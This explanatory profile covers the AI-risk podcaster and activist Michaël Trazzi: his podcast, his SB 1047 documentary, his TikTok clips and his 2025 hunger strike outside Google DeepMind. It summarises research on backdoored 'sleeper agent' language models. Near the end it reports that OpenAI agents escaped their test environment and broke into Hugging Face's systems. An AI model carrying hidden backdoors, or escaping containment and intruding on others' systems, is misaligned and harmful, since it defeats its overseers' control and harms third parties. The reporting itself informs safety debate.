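# Michaël Trazzi: from The Inside View podcast to AI-risk film and protest

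## Who is Michaël Trazzi, and what was The Inside View?

Michaël Trazzi is a French podcaster, filmmaker and activist who campaigns on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He started out as a safety researcher and then spent several years interviewing other researchers. By 2026 he was leading marches on the offices of companies where some of his old guests had worked. The main dates:

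- 2021: Trazzi starts The Inside View, a podcast and YouTube channel of long interviews about AI.
- 2024–25: He makes a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed it.
- September 2025: He goes on hunger strike outside the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), he set up there days after another activist, Guido Reichstadter, had begun a hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic.
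- 2026: His protest group, Stop the AI Race, marches in San Francisco in March and July, and Trazzi later calls a third march, to City Hall.

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Much of its technical work is called alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Trazzi's work centres on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The term excludes a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves the rest able to rebuild.

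A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it no longer is. Safety researchers watch frontier models closely because any dangerous new ability will probably appear in them first.

### From research to media

Trazzi briefly described his training in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an as-told-to essay he gave Business Insider on the fourth day of his strike, which the blog technewsforg33ks reposted. He studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety, then worked as a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. He doesn't give dates or a research topic for that job, or explain why he changed careers, saying only, "Over time, I transitioned into media". In 2025, he mentioned on the funding website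 Manifund that he still took contracts for machine-learning engineering as well as for video.

### What an inside view is

The podcast takes its name from a forecasting term for a prediction based on the details of the case. To take an inside view of how long a kitchen renovation will take, you list the jobs, estimate the time for each and add them up. For an outside view, you would instead look at how long other people's kitchens took. On the podcast's website, Trazzi quotes a similar definition, in which "reference class forecasting" is another name for the outside view. He writes there that he wants the show to be a place for people to talk through their own inside views on whether AI threatens humanity's survival.

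In January 2024, Trazzi interviewed the activist Holly Elmore for The Inside View episode *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She objected to the reassuring comparison between AI and earlier technologies, many of which people worried about and civilisation survived. She argued that this record looks so good partly because people leave weapons out of it, and that mechanising intelligence may be different enough that you have to reason about how AI itself works. People can also reason their way into nonsense one plausible step at a time, but in a two-hour interview listeners can at least follow the steps and see which one to reject.

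Trazzi wanted guests who disagreed with him. One was Breandan Considine, a doctoral student at McGill University who was far more relaxed about AI than most alignment researchers. In the episode notes for *The Inside View*, Trazzi wrote that he disagreed with many of Considine's assumptions, and that he invited people with differing inside views so that the AI community would talk and coordinate more. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, he said that talking to sceptics had taught him where alignment arguments "might be wrong or simply overconfident" (*All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*).

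### The guests

The first episodes varied widely in topic. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research collective EleutherAI, discussed the language model GPT-3. Other guests talked about brain-computer interfaces, digital collectibles and a home-built machine-learning computer that cost €25,000.

In 2022 the show focused on a debate about scaling. Ethan Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal AI institute Mila, argued that "scale is all you need", meaning that bigger models trained on more data will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can). Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill, followed with the objection that AGI isn't a coherent concept. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, then argued against what he had named "scaling maximalism".

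After that, more of the guests were safety researchers. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind discussed her team's opinions on the arguments that AGI would ruin everything. Neel Nanda, also of DeepMind, spent two hours on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by looking inside it. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, talked about coordination between AI developers. He later spoke at one of Trazzi's marches.

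Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, returned to the podcast in February 2024 to explain his work on "sleeper agents". His group had trained models with a hidden backdoor, for example to insert security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training, but it persisted. Hubinger was most surprised that training against examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes made the backdoor more robust. Listeners need a good deal of background knowledge to follow episodes like this one.

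Other guests opposed any slowdown in AI progress. Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal, explained her reasons. Emil Wallner, a friend of Trazzi's who ran a photo-colourising company, defended open source and acceleration for an hour and forty minutes.

### Slowing down, before the protests

Trazzi's interest in slowing AI goes back at least to 2022, when he interviewed Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. They first discussed why advocating a slowdown might do net harm, then why the idea was taboo, and then the common objections one at a time. She put the chance of AI destroying the world at 7%. The episode came out before November 2022. That December, Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world can try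 to build a safer one first, or try to stop anyone from building such machines while nobody knows how dangerous they are. She thought the second option deserved at least some consideration.

The January 2024 conversation with Elmore went further into tactics. Elmore ran the American branch of PauseAI, a protest movement, and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of more capable models. Trazzi challenged her for much of the interview.

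His first doubt was that a pause might achieve more if it came later, because safety researchers had got much more done, perhaps ten times more than in 2019, once they had real language models to study. Elmore answered that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She also wanted the world to pause well short of danger, so that a cheat who gathered enough computing power still couldn't reach it in one jump.

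Elmore took another objection more seriously. Algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so the first big model afterwards might be a leap beyond anything researchers understood. She replied that if nobody were allowed to train frontier models, chipmakers would lose their biggest customers and build fewer chips, leaving less computing power for such a leap. Trazzi wondered whether someone might still design a better chip on paper and build it as soon as the pause ended. Neither of them knew, and Elmore suggested asking a chip expert.

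Trazzi distinguished what ought to happen ("we should probably stop everything") from what governments could realistically be persuaded to do before 2030. His engineer friends wanted to know which chips would need a licence and whether they could still share them. He also sketched, with numbers he made up on the spot, why the head of a leading AI company would race anyway. In his example, someone far enough ahead could choose their own level of risk at the end, 10% if they spent a month on safety or 5% if they spent ten months.

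The exchange about protest is the most interesting one in hindsight. Elmore was planning a demonstration at OpenAI over its dealings with the Pentagon, and Trazzi thought it risky to accuse the company of something nobody had clearly established. He asked whether she had a specific demand, smaller than pausing everything. She found small demands performative, because OpenAI would refuse them anyway and they had never brought her any recruits. When he asked about turning up day after day, she said that even one person outside OpenAI for long enough could do some good. He suspected that stigma would only make the employees angrier. Twenty months later Trazzi was doing this himself, outside a different company and with a specific demand. He didn't necessarily get the idea from her, but he already knew the objections, since he had raised several of them in their conversation.

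### Who was listening

The Inside View had a small audience. According to figures Trazzi gave donors in early 2024, most episodes drew 500 to 1,000 plays, counting a download or more than a minute of listening as a play. The most popular episode, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, had 3,000 plays and 35,000 video views. The episode with Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had as many video views but fewer than half as many plays. Sixteen supporters on the subscription site Patreon brought in about $100 a month.

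People who listened tended to like it. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with people who worry about AI, recommended the channel in 2022. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Michael Trazzi* quotes him as calling it "pretty high context" but a good way to keep up "if you know the basics". He later linked to the Grace interview, part of which was titled "Contra Scott Alexander", and said he wasn't sure she disagreed with him.

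On Manifund, where people post charitable projects and donors fund them publicly, Cameron Holmes wrote that the show had introduced him to alignment when he was an outsider. Kunvar Thaman gave $500 and blamed the show's low audience numbers on marketing. Wallner called the show one of the best podcasts for the AI safety community, though he was a paying supporter and had been a guest twice. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund, gave only a token amount. He said he hadn't listened much, and he worried about the view counts and whether the videos had helped anyone.

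Holmes's single comment is the best evidence on that last point. Nanda, a former guest, guessed in 2025 that many of the channel's viewers were already interested in AI safety. He meant this as a compliment to the audience, but it also suggests that the show mostly reached people who needed no introduction to the subject.

### The 52 videos, and the end of the interviews

Chen and the others were commenting on a plan to publish 52 explainers and podcasts in a year, one a week. Trazzi asked for $40,000, mainly as salary, with some money for travel and outside help. The number of videos would scale with the funding, so he would make 26 for half the amount. He had made five explainers by then, with 1,000 to 5,000 views each. He had recently made five videos in six weeks, which by his own estimate worked out to about 43 a year, already short of the target. He warned in the application that he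 might underestimate how long a good video takes and that other commitments might take up his time.

By August 2024 he had made about thirty videos, going by his progress report and the podcast feed. Twenty-three of these were daily uploads from May and June. They included eight walkthroughs of research papers, four animated explainers and a series in which he talked to an AI therapist every day for a week. He had promised 52 videos only in return for the full $40,000, so the lower total was not clearly a failure.

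Trazzi's interviews became less frequent after the summer of 2023. The episode list for *The Inside View* has 21 entries for that year, ten of them from July and August, when he was attempting a video a day. The list then has a gap from the end of September to January 2024, when he posted an hour-long retrospective. Seven more entries follow, but not all of them were new interviews by him. The Jeffrey Ladish episode was a year-old recording, other people questioned Ethan Perez of Anthropic, and the May episode was largely a crosspost from another show. Regular interviewing had effectively stopped by the end of February. The last entry, on August 23, 2024, is a conversation with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, which PodcastAI also lists as the latest episode.

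Trazzi doesn't say in his Manifund updates or forum comments why he left the podcast format. He only explains a later change, from shooting his own short videos to posting clips of other people's interviews on TikTok. He had run out of footage, and the clips reached far more people. The podcast's small audience and the $100 a month make it plausible that he gave it up because so few people heard it, but this is a guess.

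In the August update, Trazzi said he was flying to San Francisco in September to meet people who worked full-time on AI safety, and he asked for money to stay longer and record more interviews in person. But donors next funded a documentary on SB 1047. Ryan Kidd said his contribution to the 52-video project was to cover the film's minimal costs, $15,000.

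## How was the SB 1047 film funded and made, and whom did it reach?

Trazzi travelled to San Francisco in September 2024. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign or veto SB 1047. Trazzi spent September and October filming people who had fought over the bill.

### The bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, announced his plans for SB 1047 in September 2023 and published the bill in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

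The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and two other advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs but did not endorse it. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits or impose a duty of reasonable care.

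### Balance, and what Trazzi learned

By late October Trazzi had his footage but not the money to edit it. In *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary* (2024), he asked donors to pay for a one-hour film with "a balanced view of perspectives from both proponents and opponents". He hoped each side would understand the other better before the next bill, and that journalists and legislators would use the film as a reference.

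Trazzi had recorded 23 interviews: ten with opponents, eight with supporters, two with journalists and three with people in between. He added the in-between group after one interviewee objected mildly to being called a proponent. Supporters got more interview time than opponents, despite being fewer. All eight supporters, including Wiener and people from each sponsoring group, sat for one to three hours each, while six of the ten opponents got about 15 minutes each. None of the interviewees worked for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz.

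Nevin Freeman, who donated $5,000, asked early on for opponents to explain clearly why they opposed the bill, and expected this to be the hardest part of their interviews to get right. Trazzi later acknowledged that he had cut some valid criticisms to focus on the story of the bill. Leonard Tang, who runs an AI start-up, had argued for regulating the applications of AI instead. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill too weak and wanted strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Viewers probably learn more about how the bill failed than about whether it should have become law.

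Trazzi's conclusions, published a week after the release, were also mostly about politics. His main one was that Anthropic took a middle position to please both its safety-minded employees, who wanted it to support the bill, and Amazon, a major investor. Amazon also rents out computing power and, he wrote, disliked a rule requiring cloud providers to check who their largest customers are. His explanation fits Anthropic's lukewarm public position, but it is a claim about motives inside a private company, and the October list included nobody from Anthropic or Amazon. OpenAI's case was odder, since it opposed the bill although Microsoft, its biggest backer, did not.

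Trazzi also traced a set of talking points from Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi. He pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up and that Pelosi had a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. The repeated arguments and financial ties justify a closer look, but they don't show that anyone was insincere. Trazzi went to a party celebrating the veto and met many founders who were sincerely worried about open-source AI.

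Critics had said that the bill would force developers to put a kill switch in models that anyone can download. He found that the bill did not require this, even before amendments made that explicit. But he agreed with critics that the liability rules would have discouraged Meta from releasing such models.

### Who paid

Trazzi raised about $143,000 for the film, according to his *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* (2025) on Manifund. About $119,000 came through the film's Manifund page and $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The remaining $4,000 was a regrant, which is a grant from someone whom a funder has given a budget to distribute at their own discretion. It came through the older 52-video project from Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kidd also gave $6,000 through the film's own page without stating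 a reason.

The film was crowdfunded, but a few people paid for most of it. Trazzi's transaction list shows 32 gifts on the film's page. Of these, 18 were for $300 or less and totalled under $1,500. The largest, $41,162, was more than a third of the Manifund money and came from a donor the list doesn't name. Swante Scholz gave $23,140 in four instalments. He liked the choice of interviewees and wanted more documentaries of this kind. An unsigned Manifund appeal by a $10,000 donor, probably Austin Chen, described the film as a rare chance to fund a high-quality video that people outside the AI safety world might see.

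Trazzi spent $157,000, about $14,000 more than his funding. He doesn't say who covered the difference. His own salary was about 9% of the spending, or roughly $14,000, so if he covered the difference himself, he earned almost nothing for directing the film. He later said he had paid himself for only two of the eight or nine months he worked on it.

### Why it took 27 weeks

| | Plan, October 2024 | Result |
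|---|---|---|
| Length | One hour | 30 minutes |
| Time | Ten weeks, or six with more money | 27 weeks |
| Cost | $35,000 for ten weeks, $55,000 for six | $157,000 |
| Release | January 2, 2025, or December 5, 2024 | May 5, 2025 |
| YouTube views | 100,000 within two months | About 20,000 when he wrote the post-mortem |

The six-week plan worked out to about $920 per finished minute. The film cost about $5,200 per minute.

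The film's first delay began when The Curve, an AI conference, offered Trazzi a screening in November. He hired an editor and rushed out a cut of an hour and five minutes, but he didn't keep the editor or the software, and much of the work had to be redone. Still, when Chen asked about this, Trazzi said the conference itself hadn't slowed him down. The rough cut helped him recruit more experienced people, and at the conference he met guests who introduced him to large donors.

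Trazzi also polled 21 viewers before and after the screening, and their understanding of the different positions on the bill rose by 1.4 points. He considered his goal met, but the goal suggested in the proposal was an average of at least 7 out of 10 among the people he had interviewed. He also found only a weak correlation between viewers' opinion of the bill and their willingness to recommend the film. He took this as a sign that the film appealed to both sides, though a poll of 21 people at an AI conference is weak evidence of balance.

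In December Trazzi looked for a permanent editor, and then the holidays interrupted the work. In January he couldn't afford to hire help for the editor, and the Los Angeles wildfires disrupted the editor's life. After more money arrived, he hired two more editors, two motion-graphics designers, a composer and an archival producer. Seven people worked full-time in February and March. Music, graphics and sound mostly had to wait until March because they depend on a final edit.

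Trazzi attributes the overrun both to raising more than he had asked for, which meant hiring many people, and to being short of money. Both can be true because he started with a budget for a small film and the money for a bigger one arrived in pieces. He kept pausing to raise funds and then to recruit, whereas with the full sum at the start he might have hired everyone at once.

In November he had set a new target of releasing the film before the next California bill or just after it. Wiener presented SB 53 at the end of February 2025. Trazzi's film was ready about a month later, but he spent most of April waiting for distributors. The New York Times's short-documentary series and Wired showed strong interest, he says, but the film didn't fit their publication policies. He put it on YouTube and X himself.

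Trazzi wrote that next time he would find a distributor first, enter festivals before releasing the film online and budget more for marketing. He would start with the whole team in place, which he thought would have saved two months, and work in person, which would have saved another month. He would also spend more of the opening explaining what AI safety is and why anyone would regulate AI. That last change may matter most for the size of the audience, because viewers who have never heard of SB 1047 have little reason to watch half an hour about its veto.

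### Reach

The film's 20,000 YouTube views totaled 2,500 hours of viewing, or seven and a half minutes per view, and it cost about $63 per hour viewed. An earlier short film by Trazzi had drawn about 40,000 views on a minimal budget, and his later video about the hunger strike got slightly more viewing time for less than a tenth of the money.

The $63 figure excludes another 100,000 views on X, though a view there can last only a few seconds. It also excludes the audience at The Curve and anyone who has watched since the post-mortem. The film may have helped other productions too, since a member of the crew later co-made *Making God*, another documentary on AI risk, and Trazzi recommended other crew members to people producing AI safety videos.

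Trazzi didn't report any influence on lawmakers, though such influence could outweigh all of this. He wanted to send the film to legislators in Britain and the United States if he could raise the money. He also said he was in talks to present it at the UK Parliament, but that doesn't mean Parliament ever hosted a screening.

Trazzi says filmmakers and several news outlets told him the film was very well edited and belonged on a streaming service. Chen thought it was well done, but added that as a funder he might be biased.

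### The TikTok clips

In the summer of 2025, Trazzi began posting clips of a few minutes or less, mostly from other people's interviews. In four weeks they drew 1.3 million views on TikTok and YouTube. He asked for $40,000 on Manifund to continue full-time for 20 weeks, and later lowered the goal to $29,700, which he raised.

Trazzi argued that short video was neglected. Most AI safety outreach was for people who watch long YouTube videos, while TikTok had 150 million active users in Britain and the United States, many of them young. As an example of the talent he hoped to find, he named Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work at the Center for AI Safety. But Blair was a long-time reader of LessWrong, a forum full of very long posts about AI risk, and Trazzi agreed with her that the people he wanted were more likely to be on platforms like that. She accepted that few people were making short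 videos.

His better argument was that most people who end up working on AI safety come across the ideas several times, from different sources, before they do anything. He called this progressive exposure. He had needed an interview, an article and two videos to take in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. A clip could be a viewer's first exposure even if they never clicked on anything.

The first four weeks of the grant brought about 5 million views, well above his best-case forecast of 500,000 a week. At $2,000 a week, that cost $1.60 per thousand views, compared with the $5 to $15 he quoted for TikTok advertising. But one clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, accounted for almost half the views in the first two weeks. Nathan Metzger, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that some of the most popular clips barely touched on safety. One with 600,000 views was about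 whether ChatGPT conversations stay private in a lawsuit.

The salary caused more argument than the content. Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, asked whether posting one to three clips a day was a full-time job worth $100,000 a year. He thought students, or people in poorer countries, could do it for a quarter or a fifth of the price. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts and two or three more editing, and that few people understood both AI and short video. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species and gave $2,000, agreed that the work took skill. Chen made a small donation and was happy to see the grant partly as late payment for the documentary, but Abramovitch didn't think donors should cover that.

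### What is a minute of TikTok worth?

Abramovitch had said he would look into the cost-effectiveness of such work, and in September he did. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to do for AI safety videos what the evaluator GiveWell does for global-health charities. They started with the time people spend watching and multiplied it by three weights:

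quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. An average human being counts as 1, and someone with more influence or a better chance of working on the problem counts for more.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well a minute of the video gets an important point across. The average Robert Miles video is the standard. If you would trade ten minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.1.
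- Qm is how closely the message matches the one you want to spread, from 1 down to −1 for its exact opposite.

They then divided the quality-adjusted minutes by cost, including the value of unpaid work. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the global average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy ten unadjusted minutes per dollar.

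The documentary looks poor by this method, with 150,000 minutes of viewing for $157,000, or just under one minute per dollar before weighting. Its weights would have to multiply to more than 150 to match a good channel, and the analysis put even Miles's highly valued audience at 12. The film could make up that difference only if a few of its viewers were very influential.

Trazzi objected to the analysis's figure for his clips, 18 minutes per dollar. In the comments on the version that Abramovitch and Chen posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, he said it was far too low because they had estimated his TikTok viewing time instead of using the real number. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewing time and received only views. They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted the four weeks of the grant so far, $8,000, and got 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since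 the first clip at the same rate, $26,000, arguing that otherwise anyone could look efficient by working unpaid for a while. Trazzi agreed to use that figure and, with 4.15 million minutes watched, got 160 minutes per dollar. He had called the 389 figure quality-adjusted, but it only makes sense as raw viewing time, like the 160.

The analysis gave his clips a combined weight of 0.1, while Trazzi at first estimated 2.0, from a Qa of 3, a Qf of 0.9 and a Qm of 0.75. Neel Nanda, whose donation list shows $8,000 for the TikTok grant, thought 0.1 might be reasonable for TikTok but found the 0.2 for Trazzi's YouTube channel much too low. He couldn't imagine a Qf of 0.9 for anything on TikTok, arguing that people scroll idly through the feed and, even when a clip interests them, don't leave that state of mind long enough to take in much of it.

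Trazzi conceded that 0.9 was far too high and halved it to 0.45, mainly for consistency with the 0.5 that the analysis gave a respected long-form podcast. This brought the total down to 1.0. He disputed Nanda's description of the viewers, replying that most of the viewing time came from clips longer than a minute and that 15.5% of the people who started his most popular one had watched it to the end. That figure doesn't measure how much they absorbed.

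Depending on whether the clips are given a weight of 0.1 or 1.0, they deliver about 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, not much better than paying strangers to watch, or about 160, as much as a good YouTube channel. Both numbers rest on judgement because nobody had surveyed the viewers.

A few days later Trazzi argued that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He pointed to the YouTube channel Siliconversations, where a video with at most 80,000 views had led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians. His own clips would do badly if judged by how many people acted, since, as Metzger had noticed, none of them asked viewers to do anything. Trazzi had left such requests out on purpose, because TikTok users tend to swipe away when they hear one and the video then reaches fewer people. He suggested comparing clips only with other videos that introduce newcomers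 to the subject.

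## Why did he go on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, and did it work?

Trazzi was nearly four weeks into the TikTok grant when he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He was the second person to do this at an AI company that month, and he asked for much less than the first.

### Who went on strike, and when they stopped

Guido Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on September 1, 2025. He belonged to Stop AI, a protest group that had already got into trouble for actions at OpenAI. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he left a letter for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a security guard on the first day and planned to continue until Amodei agreed to meet him.

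Trazzi started around September 5. The next day, Remmelt reposted Trazzi's opening statement on LessWrong in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (2025). Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam and joined the strike within a day or two.

Trazzi stopped after about six days, though press accounts tend to describe three men on strike. He announced the end of his strike on Thursday, September 11, after a fainting episode and on the recommendation of two doctors. A reporter who visited Reichstadter the next day, expecting to see Trazzi on a video call, learned only then that Trazzi had stopped. Reichstadter and Sheremet were still on strike on September 13. Sheremet had spoken of a strike lasting one to three weeks. Trazzi's Manifund page mistakenly dates the strike to September 2024.

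### The demand

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and to use its resources to end the race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

Trazzi's statement began in much the same way, with a call for everyone at DeepMind to do all they could to stop the race. But his concrete request was for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This is a conditional pause, which takes effect only if the other developers credibly stop too.

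In the Business Insider essay that technewsforg33ks reposted, Trazzi instead wanted Hassabis to commit not to *release* another frontier model if the others agreed to the same. This promise is weaker, because a company that stops releasing models can keep training them in private, and it also fits badly with what he feared.

### His reasons

Trazzi feared that AI would become able to automate its own research and build increasingly powerful successors without human oversight, and he thought it more likely than not that this would happen before 2030. It could happen without a public release. He did not think the models of 2025 could do catastrophic damage by themselves. He told Business Insider that people's actions didn't match the gravity of what they were discussing, and that the strike was a way of making his own actions match.

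Trazzi also wanted to support Reichstadter, and later said he probably wouldn't have been outside DeepMind without him. A LessWrong user who spoke to Trazzi before he started summed up how he expected the strike to work as "If I do this, other people might". Sheremet's arrival bore that out on a small scale.

His third reason was that employees could put pressure on their company. Shortly before his own strike, Trazzi wrote on LessWrong about why Anthropic made sense as a target, even though he considered it more careful than its competitors. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would start more arguments among staff there than at a company where few did. Amodei had also talked about AI risk so often that he would look inconsistent if he treated a striker badly. As evidence that employees mattered, Trazzi said that safety-minded staff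 and Amazon had pushed Anthropic in opposite directions on SB 1047. Even if he was right, the staff got perhaps half of what they wanted.

Trazzi made this argument about Anthropic, but much of it also applies to DeepMind. He had friends there and had interviewed some of its safety researchers. When Sheremet joined the strike, he pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trazzi thought it was reasonable to ask for a conditional promise from someone who had already said so much about safety.

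In another LessWrong comment, he divided people who worry about AI risk into three groups. Some think stopping the race is nearly impossible, so they work on making superintelligence safe. Others think nobody can build it safely while companies are racing, so they work on stopping the race. The rest are too unsure to choose and want both efforts to have enough resources. When another user objected that some people argue insincerely, he agreed that many use such arguments as an excuse for racing, and said he had meant only those who were sincerely concerned.

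He then suggested a second difference between the two sides. Alignment research may help companies justify racing, since they can cite it as proof that they are being careful. One side accepts that drawback, while the other thinks it is too serious. Trazzi didn't say in the comment which side he was on, but he had trained for the first kind of work and was now doing the second.

### Why make the promise conditional?

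In this example, two companies, A and B, both fear what they are building. Each can stop or keep racing, and the made-up scores below run from 0 (worst outcome) to 3 (best).

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each company's preferred outcome is for both to stop. But if A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping, so it races. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

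A can safely promise to stop *if B stops*, because A would never end up stopping alone. If B makes the same promise and each believes the other, both can stop. With these scores, they will keep their promises, since A gets 3 by stopping alongside B and only 2 by carrying on.

Suppose instead that racing while the other company stops is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market. Then A does better by promising to stop and breaking the promise, and B knows this. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is useless here unless someone can check and enforce it. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the AI companies as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and quotes Amodei on how hard it would be to reach an enforceable agreement to slow down. Which game they are in depends on how much their leaders fear the technology compared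 with how much they want to win.

The promise has another weakness even among honest companies, because a single refusal releases all the others, however many there are. A and B promised to stop only if everyone did, so if a company C refuses, neither has to do anything. Trazzi told Business Insider that real restraint would be possible if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all committed, but in his statement he specified all the major companies, which would presumably include Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers.

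Governments can also block a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that the Trump administration rejected one because "the Chinese won't pause". OpenAI had by then halted some of its own frontier development without any promise from a competitor, after its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

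### The argument with Mikhail Samin

A few days into the strikes, Mikhail Samin criticised them on LessWrong. He shared the strikers' fear of AI and admired their courage, but he wished they hadn't started. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful with a just demand, a good strategy, a group of supporters and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. In his view these strikes didn't meet those conditions, because no AI company would stop its work for a few outsiders. He called them "vibe-protesting", meaning that people who felt powerless had done something that seemed like it might change things, without working out whether it would.

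Trazzi replied on September 8 from outside the DeepMind office. He said most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and Samin agreed. Samin had talked to Reichstadter beforehand and got the impression that he was striking mainly because it felt like the right thing to do. Trazzi said he had thought a lot about why his own strike would do more good than harm, and that he didn't feel powerless at all. People on the street had been supportive, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony.

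They disagreed more sharply over Samin's argument that a hunger strike is a bad tool unless you want the public to see its target as a villain. Trazzi answered that he had never described Hassabis that way and asked for a source. This didn't quite answer the objection, which was about the tactic, not what Trazzi had said. Another user asked whether any protest that accuses its target of causing human extinction could avoid making that target look bad. Someone suggested that most protests attack a decision, while a hunger strike makes a person appear responsible for someone else's suffering.

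The user who had spoken to Trazzi beforehand had told him that the game theory didn't work, because the company can ignore a striker who isn't willing to die and should also ignore one who is, since his death would only deprive the cause of someone useful. This seems right as an argument against using the strike to force DeepMind to act, and Trazzi did stop when doctors advised it. But he mostly wanted attention and allies, and a strike can bring those without being a credible threat. Another reply was that if the strikers didn't intend a fast to the death, they had chosen a misleading form of protest.

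Trazzi pointed to two Business Insider pieces and three interviews in 24 hours, and The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde also covered the strike. Samin said he would partly change his mind if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. He worried that people would learn from a hunger strike only that someone was very frightened, when they need to hear that scientists take the danger seriously, and why. One commenter viewed the strike more favourably after learning that Trazzi had talked to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, a prominent researcher there who was vaguely sympathetic. Samin doubted that this would change what any of them did at work, since DeepMind already employed people who were extremely worried about AI.

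Samin's most practical objection was that the other companies would almost certainly never agree to stop unless the US government made them. He suggested asking Hassabis to call on governments to stop every company, perhaps on condition that China did the same. One commenter, though sceptical of hunger strikes, thought Samin had missed why the demand was clever. DeepMind could agree to it without giving anything up, because the other companies would refuse, and campaigners for a pause would get a major publicity win. Another user suggested that once one chief executive had answered, those who stayed silent would look worse. Samin was ready to bet against that, and he repeated that a conditional promise wouldn't stop anything if its condition was never met.

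Samin was right about how a halt would have to happen, and the commenters were probably right that the demand made good publicity. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a joint statement. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. Some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Employees were applying pressure, as Trazzi had hoped, but they directed it at the government.

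### The film

Trazzi and Samin had agreed to take stock at the end of the year, and another user set a reminder for December 20. Trazzi answered on January 8, 2026, with a 22-minute documentary. In his announcement, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026), he called the film the best follow-up he could give Samin on why he had gone on strike and what it had achieved.

Trazzi had budgeted $7,650 for an editor and a scriptwriter. He spent about $13,500 on contractors, according to his final report in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*. Editing took about $8,000, the script $1,500, and the thumbnail, sound mixing and voice-over the rest. Manifund donors and a private donor covered $4,500, and he doesn't say who paid the other $9,000. Tao Roa Lin, commenting on the project, wanted people in AI safety to feel supported in taking significant risks, and saw the strike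 as a step in that direction.

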